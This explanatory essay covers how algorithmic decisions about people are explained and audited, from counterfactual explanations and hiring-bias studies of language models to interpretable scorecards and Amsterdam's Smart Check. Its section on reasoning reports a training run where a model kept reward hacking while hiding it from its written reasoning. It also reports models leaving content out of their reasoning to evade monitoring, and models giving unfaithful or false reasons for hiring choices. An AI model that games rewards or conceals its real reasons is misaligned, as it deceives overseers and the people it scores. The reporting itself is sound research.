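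An explanation can help people find evidence that overrules a score. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that rates a vegan patient as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The patient learns from a counterfactual explanation that the rating depends on diet. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. The explanation helps the patient see that the thalassemia is worth raising, though it doesn't prove the rating wrong. This works only if the patient knows enough to make the connection, so Huang and Grote suggest that caseworkers assist people.

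Both papers propose letting people themselves test altered records on the model, which would stop the lender from choosing the most convenient counterfactual. Huang and Grote would limit the number of tests because the results can reveal private data or the model itself. If the lender returned exact scores, someone could work out all four parameters of the loan model from four well-chosen records.

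### What evaluated people want

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features. Each person made eight choices.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
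| wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

The effect of appeals changed by less than five percentage points between systems with error rates of 10% and 30%. If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, the effect should have been larger at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value these procedures partly for their own sake. Another possibility is that participants couldn't judge how useful an appeal would be, since the descriptions didn't mention how often appeals succeeded.

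The survey *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people considered decisions fairer when they got clear, individual reasons, whether a human or a machine had decided. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people judged a process fairer if they could state their views, even when it was too late to affect the decision. An explanation might likewise make people feel fairly treated without helping them find a mistake. The job seekers chose between descriptions and never received an explanation, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have used one to find an error.

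### Do explanations help decision makers catch wrong scores?

In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2025), 410 human-resources managers in Germany looked at a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without explanations and then with one of three kinds: the most important inputs, counterfactuals or the general ranking criteria. All three raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard's trustworthiness, usefulness and clarity. With counterfactuals, for example, the average rating rose from 2.81 to 3.10.

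The managers also answered five factual questions about what the dashboard showed, and the additions mostly didn't improve their answers. Among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, counterfactuals reduced the average number of correct answers from 2.93 to 2.36. Among those who rated their knowledge as high, a list of important inputs raised the average from 1.98 to 3.35. But that group had done unusually badly on the plain dashboard, so some of the improvement may be due to chance. The questions didn't test whether managers could spot an applicant the dashboard had ranked wrongly.

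In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people, few with any lending experience, each approved or refused eight loan applications. One group worked without AI, another saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four groups also saw different kinds of explanation. Explanations based on the importance of inputs did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

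The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect. The odds that participants would agree with the AI were about 3.4 times as great when its confidence was high as when it was low. Participants were also more accurate in the high-confidence cases, so their extra trust was at least partly justified.

Counterfactuals were more promising, although participants found them harder to understand than explanations based on important inputs. In a follow-up analysis, counterfactuals improved accuracy, but hardly at all when the AI was right. This suggests that they helped mainly when the AI was wrong, which is when a loan officer most needs help. But only 48 people saw counterfactuals, and the researchers had not planned this analysis as a main test.

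*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations based on formal definitions of fairness. In the experiment, 48 people made parole decisions without help, with AI, and with AI plus these explanations. As the title states, the explanations made decisions fairer. The participants were recruited online, so the experiment doesn't show whether such explanations would change the decisions of parole boards, whose members have their own experience and habits.

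## When a language model does the scoring, are its stated reasons the real ones?

A language model can score a CV and also write reasons for the score, but those reasons may leave out what determined it. The model generates both the score and the reasons by predicting text, so the reasons are a second output and not necessarily a direct report of how it reached the score.

### Where the score and the reasons come from

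An employer puts the job description, the CV and an instruction into one prompt. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer of the network updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it. The model then uses the last token's final list to calculate a number for every token that could come next, and converts these numbers into probabilities.

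Suppose the employer asks whether to interview an applicant, and the model calculates 2.3 for "Yes" and 2.1 for "No". If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "Yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%. If a different name on the same CV lowers the number for "Yes" by 0.4, the probability falls to 45%, and software that always takes the more likely token will reject the applicant. When the employer asks for a score out of ten, the model chooses among numbers in the same way.

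If the prompt asks for the decision first and the reasons second, the reasons can't have influenced the decision. The model writes them as a likely continuation of a text in which someone has just rejected the applicant. If the prompt asks for the reasons first, they can influence the decision, because the model calculates each new token from everything before it, including its own words. But the applicant's name is still in the prompt, and it can affect the decision directly or affect which reasons the model writes without appearing in any of them.

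### How to test a stated reason

An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds like a good reason. To test faithfulness, researchers change one detail of a CV, such as the name. If the decision changes, they check whether the written reasons mention that detail. A decision can also change by chance, because software often picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Researchers therefore compare many pairs of CVs and look for a consistent difference.

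This test can show that a model's stated reasons are unfaithful, but not that they are complete. Researchers who vary only the names won't discover that a model marks people down for a gap in employment.

### An experiment with realistic hiring prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied this test to hiring. They gave language models real CVs from people in information technology and asked whether to interview each person. They changed only the name and pronouns on each CV, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and included one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt.

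With simple prompts, these instructions worked. For the four models with public weights, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Adding text from Meta's page raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B, one of the four models, from 2 to 11 points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when they answered only "Yes" or "No".

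Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions against discrimination, but individual combinations of model, prompt and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. Any bias favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so those passages were not the main cause.

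The written reasoning didn't reveal any of this. The researchers searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had learned to write longer reasoning through reinforcement learning. In one setting, its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants. Its decisions on 63 CVs changed with the name and pronouns, but the model never acknowledged them in its reasoning.

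In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", though their CVs were the same. In both texts, it praised the candidate's long experience but noted that this was in government and the military and that the CV's format could be better. It concluded that Williams's skills would transfer to a technology company, but that Baker's lack of experience at such a company might keep him out of the top group.

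Someone who read only Baker's rejection would probably have found nothing wrong with it. One can defend such reasons as incomplete rather than invented, since they may explain why the CV was close to the limit. They explain why someone might reject this person, but not why this person was rejected and an otherwise identical one was not. A discrimination complaint concerns that difference in treatment, which only the name and pronouns explain.

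A few of the 63 changes may have been due to chance, in which case there was nothing to acknowledge, but chance wouldn't produce a consistent gap of 10 points. Finding no mentions in 63 cases is also compatible with a true mention rate of up to about 5%. The models are now one or two years old, so the size of their bias is weak evidence about current ones. The finding that reading the reasons was no substitute for comparing the decisions is likely to last longer.

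### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the bias by changing the model's activations as it ran, without changing its parameters. The method relies on earlier findings that language models often represent a concept as a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in an activation.

A toy model with only two numbers per activation shows the steps:

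1. Run the model on many texts about people from each group and average the activations. Suppose the averages are (4, 3) for one group and (1, −1) for the other.
2. Subtract one average from the other, which gives (3, 4), and divide by its length, 5. The result, *u* = (0.6, 0.8), is the direction that separates the groups.
3. Measure how far each average lies along *u* by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The first average lies at 4.8 and the second at −0.2, so the midpoint, *b*, is 2.3.
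4. Move every new activation *v* along *u* until it lies at the midpoint:

*v*(new) = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Suppose the same CV produces a different activation under each of two names:

| Name on the CV | Activation before | Position along *u* | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | (5, 1) | 3.8 | (4.1, −0.2) |
| second | (2, −3) | −1.2 | (4.1, −0.2) |

After the edit, the activations are identical, so later layers cannot distinguish the names. In a real model, each activation has thousands of numbers, and the activations for two names may also differ along other directions, so they match only approximately after the edit. Karvonen and Marks used one direction for race and another for gender, and applied the edit to every token in every layer. Before dividing by length in step 2, they also divided each number in the difference by its usual variation, so that a few highly variable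 numbers would not dominate.

The researchers found the directions using artificial texts, then tested the edit on the real CVs. In the four models with public weights, the edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white one. This is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college, because the researchers had built the race direction without using colleges.

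The edit had a cost, which varied between models. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of applicants the models accepted under realistic prompts:

| Model | MMLU before and after | Acceptance rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
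| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias. That probably doesn't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B, because moving everyone to the midpoint should leave the average rate roughly where it was. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient toward all applicants under realistic prompts. With simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, no model's acceptance rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

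An employer needs access to a model's activations to use this method, so it can't edit a commercial model that only accepts prompts. The employer also has to know which attribute to remove. Unlike circuit tracing, which tries to show how a model reached an answer, the edit removes one influence and leaves the others unexplained.

### Inferring what the model gives weight to

Researchers can work out how much each attribute matters to a model from the scores it gives, without asking for its reasons. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and fictional profiles of freelance software developers in France. They built 10,800 profiles from every combination of a set of attributes, paired each with 16 project descriptions, and had the model score all 172,800 pairs out of ten. Because every attribute varied independently of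 the others, the difference in average score between profiles with different values of one attribute shows the effect of that attribute alone.

| Change to a strong profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| one year of experience when the project requires five | −2.25 |
| no past projects, ratings or badge on the platform | −1.2 |
| a substantially different set of skills | −0.7 |
| preference for remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
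| bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European female name instead of European male | +0.002 |
| Arabic male name instead of European male | +0.001 |

The last two effects are too small to distinguish from zero. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The model may still calculate its scores in some other way, and the fit would probably be worse for ordinary CVs, which are less uniform than these profiles.

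Weights like these provide a check on the stated reasons. The model lowered the scores of people who charged less than the client offered, and its stated reason was sometimes that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". It barely penalized people who wanted part-time work, and its stated reason was that schedules were negotiable. In both cases the explanation fits the measured effect, so the written reasons are not always misleading, but the fit doesn't prove that the model reached its score that way.

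The model's treatment of each group also varied with the profile, which the averages don't show. With a perfectly matching profile, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 smaller for Arabic names, so those applicants scored slightly higher than European men with the same profile. These effects are tiny compared with the 2.25 points for experience, but they could decide the order of two nearly equal candidates. Demographic attributes mattered more when the researchers asked the model to rank profiles side by side instead of scoring them separately.

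Weights show what influences a score, but not whether the model picks the right people. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of artificial CVs in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. The models could choose either candidate or neither. When the candidates differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87 to 93% of pairs, GPT-5 in 83 to 90% and Llama 3.3 70B in 44 to 50%. With three extra qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. When the models erred, they usually chose neither candidate rather than the weaker one. They did somewhat worse on real CVs.

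When the two candidates were equally qualified, the right answer was to choose neither, but most of the models picked one in more than 10% of pairs. Some of their justifications described the qualifications as equal and then gave a false reason for the choice, such as "better formatting" when the formats were similar. An employer can catch this kind of error by comparing the reason with the CV. The omission in Todd Baker's case is harder to catch because nothing in his CV contradicts the justification.

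### Why studies disagree about who benefits

When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, several picked white men least often, much as Karvonen and Marks had found. The researchers suspect that training meant to prevent bias against minorities had overcorrected. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Other experiments have found an advantage for men or for ethnic majorities, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers asked and varied.

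A model might favor women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions covering two genders and six ethnic groups. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

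Gender can also affect a model's estimate through the wording of a CV. In the main experiment, the male versions used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the female ones "empathetic" and "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns in a further test on 300 CVs and four models. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2 to 1.5% in three of the models when they played the ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played the expert. The male-coded wording raised it in every case. An experiment that changes only names would therefore miss the effect of wording, and one that changes both together wouldn't show how much of the difference is due to the name.

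Keita and colleagues also had the models write a short recommendation for each candidate. The recommendations used warmer adjectives for the female versions, but this mostly reflected the wording of the CVs. The name, title and pronouns had hardly any detectable effect on the adjectives, even in models where they affected the salary. Checking only the tone of the recommendations for gender bias would therefore have missed an effect on pay. The models wrote the recommendations in response to separate requests, so the recommendations were not explanations of the salaries.

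Bias also depends on the country and the groups compared. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 models on CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names but listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The models could accurately identify the intended ethnicity and gender. They tended to favor the details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, and ranked those associated with Malay and Indian candidates lowest. Some details may have looked relevant to the job, as membership of a robotics club might. But none of the jobs required a particular language, and when only the stated language differed, all four models tested this way still chose the Chinese version most often.

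In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 real applications, with personal details removed, instead of matched CVs. They compared language models with a product made by their employer, the hiring-software company Eightfold. GPT-4o gave a score at or above its median to 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants and 66% of Black applicants. The applicants differed in their experience and in the jobs they applied for, so these gaps combine any bias in the model with differences between the applications. The gaps can still matter legally, but they don't contradict an experiment in which Black applicants had an advantage when the CVs were identical.

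An employer therefore has to test its own system by running matched CVs through its own prompt, for its own jobs, because general findings about whether language models favor men or women may not apply to it. Asking the model for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In tests by Tan and colleagues where models compared two CVs, asking for a short rationale before the decision raised the average gap between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall pattern.

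### Can training make the reasons less informative?

If a developer rewards a model for how its reasoning reads, the reasoning may change more than the behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to a high reward) mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

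The same thing could happen with a model that scores people. If a developer penalizes a model only for mentioning an applicant's race in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by ignoring race or by using it without saying so. Google's run didn't involve hiring, though, and it doesn't show why the models tested by Karvonen and Marks never mentioned names. The run also shows that written reasoning can be informative, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning at the end of training.

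Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

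Judging a CV probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem. A current model can therefore probably reach a score without writing anything down, and whatever it writes may have little influence on the result. Karvonen and Marks had similarly suggested that written reasoning may be more faithful in tasks where the model can't reach the answer without it, and that screening CVs isn't such a task. However, AISI's result concerns what models can do, and it doesn't show that a particular model ignored its stated reasons when it scored a particular person.

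AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The reasons for a hiring decision usually run to a few sentences, so length would not stop a model from leaving something out. But the models in this test were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

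An employer can make the score depend on what the model writes by splitting the task in two. First, a model reads the CV and lists the applicant's qualifications against the job's requirements. Then a fresh copy of the model scores the applicant from that list alone. The applicant's name can now affect the score only by changing the list, for example if the model describes the same job as "led a team" for one applicant and "worked in a team" for another. The employer can check for this by comparing the lists for CVs that differ only in the name, and applicants can check the list against their own record. In the second step, the model may still weigh the listed qualifications in ways its stated reasons don't reveal.

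## Would a model simple enough to read do as well?

Once a language model has turned a CV into a list of qualifications, the employer can score the list with a table of points instead of another language model. The table might give two points for a degree and one for each year of experience up to five. Because the table is the whole calculation, the reasons read from it are the real reasons for the score. A model whose own calculation a person can follow is called interpretable.

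### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for models simple enough to read. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be right in every case. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and people could use it instead. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it can't tell whether it is right in their case.

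An explanation can match every output and still describe the wrong calculation. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS scores and claimed that the system depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that uses race could imitate a system that doesn't.

She also objects to complexity itself. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If the people entering them get 1% wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know this.

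Rudin argues that readable models are not much worse at predicting than complex ones, at least for tabular data, meaning records with a fixed list of meaningful inputs. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

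Her theoretical argument relies on the Rashomon set, the set of models that are about equally accurate on the same data. If that set is very large, it probably includes some simple models. She offers this as a conjecture, so it has to be tested separately on each kind of data.

### Points, rules and curves

A points scorecard adds up small whole numbers. Rudin presents one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It assigns up to two points for prior arrests, one for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts one if the person is 40 or over.

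| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

This is logistic regression in which the log odds are the score minus 1. A program called RiskSLIM chose the points by minimizing the usual loss plus a penalty, *λ*, for every input used. It allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10, which makes training much harder because the points can't be adjusted gradually. With 20 inputs there are about 3 × 10^26 possible scorecards, and the program has to rule out most of them without trying them.

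A rule list is a series of if-then tests, and the first one that applies decides the case. The program CORELS produced this list from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
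4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus *λ* times the number of rules. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the predictions to be included.

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

*f* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *b* is a constant, and each curve can have any shape. The curve for age, for example, might fall steeply until 30 and then flatten out. To score someone, one reads a value off each curve and adds the values up. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) treats scorecards as a special case of linear models, which are a special case of additive models.

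The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, builds a curve for each input from boosted trees that use only that input. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), its accuracy is comparable to that of opaque models such as random forests. Developers can also add a grid for a pair of inputs that interact, and a person can still read the grid as a two-way table.

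### The loan model without its interaction

The loan formula, −3 + 2*u* + 0.5*d* + 1.5*ud*, isn't additive because of its last term. Suppose a lender drops that term and trains the rest again on equal numbers of the four kinds of applicant in the first example. If the original formula gives the true risks, the new one comes out at about

*f* = −3.76 + 3.02*u* + 1.57*d*

| Credit in use (*u*) | Missed payments (*d*) | True default risk | Additive model |
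|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 23% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 14% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 66% | 63% |

All four decisions stay the same, since the cutoff is about 27%. The additive model understates the risk of combining high card use with a missed payment, and offsets this by overstating the risk of either one alone. As a result, the lender refuses a loan to someone who has no missed payments and uses 95% of their credit, because the model puts their risk at 29% when it is really 25%.

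In return, the model is easier to explain. A rise of 0.1 in card use adds 0.3 to any applicant's score. When the lender divides the gap between two applicants' scores among the inputs, each input's share is the same whatever order the inputs change in, so there is no shared effect for the Shapley value to split. The shares still depend on which reference applicant the lender chooses.

### Recidivism and home-equity loans

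In a comparison that is now dated, Rudin reports that the rule list above has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data, although the list uses only age, sex and prior offenses. Contrary to a common impression, COMPAS is opaque because the company keeps it secret. According to Rudin, experts designed it without standard machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it.

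Newer results on these data also show little benefit from complexity. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, trained additive networks on records of 5,278 defendants. The model was correct for 66.5% of the people in the test without interactions between inputs, 67.4% with all pairs of inputs, and 68.0% with selected pairs. The lowest and highest results differ by 16 people out of 1,056, which could be chance. A readable model loses little accuracy here partly because no model predicts rearrest well.

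The standard credit example is a set of 10,000 home-equity credit records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Half of the borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a payment, but that share reflects how the dataset was sampled, not a normal portfolio. In 2018 FICO held a competition and told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. An additive model won one of the prizes, and Rudin writes that the opaque models performed no better.

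Refaeli and colleagues also trained additive networks on the FICO data. The one with all pairs of inputs was right about 72% of the people in the test, and the one with only selected pairs was right about 74%. Including every pair therefore didn't help, but both networks are additive, so this doesn't test a readable model against an opaque one.

### Stronger competitors

Results on wider collections of data are less favorable. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability, but the best opaque models have improved since then.

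The new competitors are tabular foundation models. Their developers train a large network on many tables, often synthetic ones. A lender then gives the network its past borrowers' records and outcomes along with a new applicant's record, and the network predicts the applicant's outcome without changing any parameters. Because the parameters were not fitted to the lender's borrowers, an applicant who asks how other people's records affected the score needs an explanation of how the network used those records when it computed the score.

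*TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that ranks methods for tabular data by how often they beat one another. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give its rankings of 99 entries on 51 datasets as of autumn 2026. The ratings work as in chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a lead of 400 points means that a method should win ten times for each loss. The table shows four of the entries, with the last three tuned and combined from several versions:

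| Method | Rating | Expected to beat the explainable boosting machine | Average amount by which the best method's error is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 97% of the time | 8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | | 21% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 34% |

A method's rating measures how often it wins, even if only by a small margin, so the last column is more useful for judging how much performance is lost by using a readable model. One common measure of a credit model is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. If the readable model has an AUC of 0.80, it falls 0.20 short of a perfect score, and reducing that shortfall by 21% would raise the AUC to about 0.84, a substantial improvement for a large lender. But the 21% is an average over many subjects, and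 Rudin reports no such gap on the FICO data.

Evidence from credit is consistent with the rankings. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets about default. Recent foundation models did best on average, and their gains were largest where there were few records or few defaults. *TabTune* (2025), a paper on software for using such models, puts their usual advantage over boosted trees at two to four percentage points of accuracy.

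Rudin's claim therefore fits some important data about people, but it is no longer safe as a general rule. A lender also has no reliable guide to which readable model will work best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and one other method usually did best at predicting quantities. But for yes-or-no outcomes, which are what most decisions about people involve, the ranking of methods wasn't stable, and the characteristics of the data didn't reliably predict which method would do best.

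Foundation models might also help produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which takes a table of past cases and outputs the curves of an additive model in one pass.

### Guarantees for additive networks

A neural additive model learns each input's curve with a small neural network. This structure makes it possible to prove which inputs determined a decision. Refaeli and colleagues call a set of inputs sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other inputs vary within a stated range. They look for the smallest such set, which would give a short explanation with a guarantee.

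Finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is fairly easy in a model without interactions. Suppose a refused applicant's score is 2 points above the cutoff, and four inputs could lower it by at most 0.3, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.2 points. The first two could lower it by 0.9 in total, which isn't enough to change the decision, so the lender can leave them out. Any three could lower it by at least 2.4, so the other two inputs are sufficient and no smaller set would be. A verifier has to find the worst case for each curve, but the number of times it must run grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

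When inputs interact, their separate effects can't simply be added. In the original loan model, the refused applicant's score of 0.65 could fall by up to 3.15 if only card use varied, and by up to 1.85 if only missed payments did. If both varied, it could fall by up to 3.65, not by their sum of 5. A program therefore has to consider inputs in combination. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is then as hard as it is for general networks, even when no interaction involves more than some fixed number of inputs. Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier runs can grow exponentially in the worst case.

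They offer two ways around this. The first lets an input take different values in different terms at once, which can't happen in reality. The terms' worst cases can then be added up again, so any set that passes is certainly sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. The second restricts the model to interactions within small, separate groups of inputs and treats each group as a single input.

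On the FICO data, the second method needed an average of 21% of the 22 inputs, or between four and five, and took about 12 minutes per person. Two simpler search methods returned 55% and 62% of the inputs. However, the guarantee covered changes of only a tenth of a standard deviation in the numerical inputs left out. When the first method was tested on heart patients, allowing the full range of values raised the average from 29% of the 13 inputs to 61%, or about eight. For many people, a short explanation with a strong guarantee may not exist.

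### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Accuracy and readability don't make a model fair, as the city of Amsterdam found when it built one to screen welfare applications. Staff normally decided which applications looked wrong enough to pass to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The model, Smart Check, was meant to make that decision instead. The city wanted it to reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that ended in rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documents and had the city run further tests on its data.

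The City of Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56 and sent them to an investigator. The city wrote in its public register that the system made clear which data had led to a flag.

The city trained the model on past investigations and then tried it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why the choice of fairness measure matters:

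| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The third measure makes the model look biased against Dutch applicants, while the others make it look biased against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the staff had been.

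To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and among the remaining cases it did the reverse. This removed most of the gap in wrongful flags by nationality, but an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city then used the corrected model on all new applications for three months in 2023 (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the city's register). This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the system.

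The cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, but in practice staff had flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cutoff. No one has found a similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. The evidence is also limited because the city ran the tests itself and could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

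Readability did help the city show which inputs the model used and how. The city also gave outsiders the code, whereas Rotterdam said it had never tested its own welfare model for such bias. But no one could have seen from the 15 curves that the model would wrongly flag more women in the summer of 2023, because that depended on who applied and what investigators found. The curves also couldn't correct the labels, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation.

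### Proxies, long formulas and video

Leaving out nationality did not stop the first model from treating nationalities differently, because other inputs can stand in for it. An additive model at least shows exactly how much each input contributes to such differences. The gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of the gaps between their average values on each input's curve. If one group's average card use is 0.6 and another's is 0.4, card use contributes 3.02 × 0.2, or about 0.6, to the gap in the additive loan model. The lender needs to know each person's group to calculate this, and people can still disagree about whether an input is fair to use.

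Sometimes a readable model lets anyone see a problem and object to it. The first rule in the Broward County list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. Rudin lists sex as an optional input, so a developer could train a new list without it.

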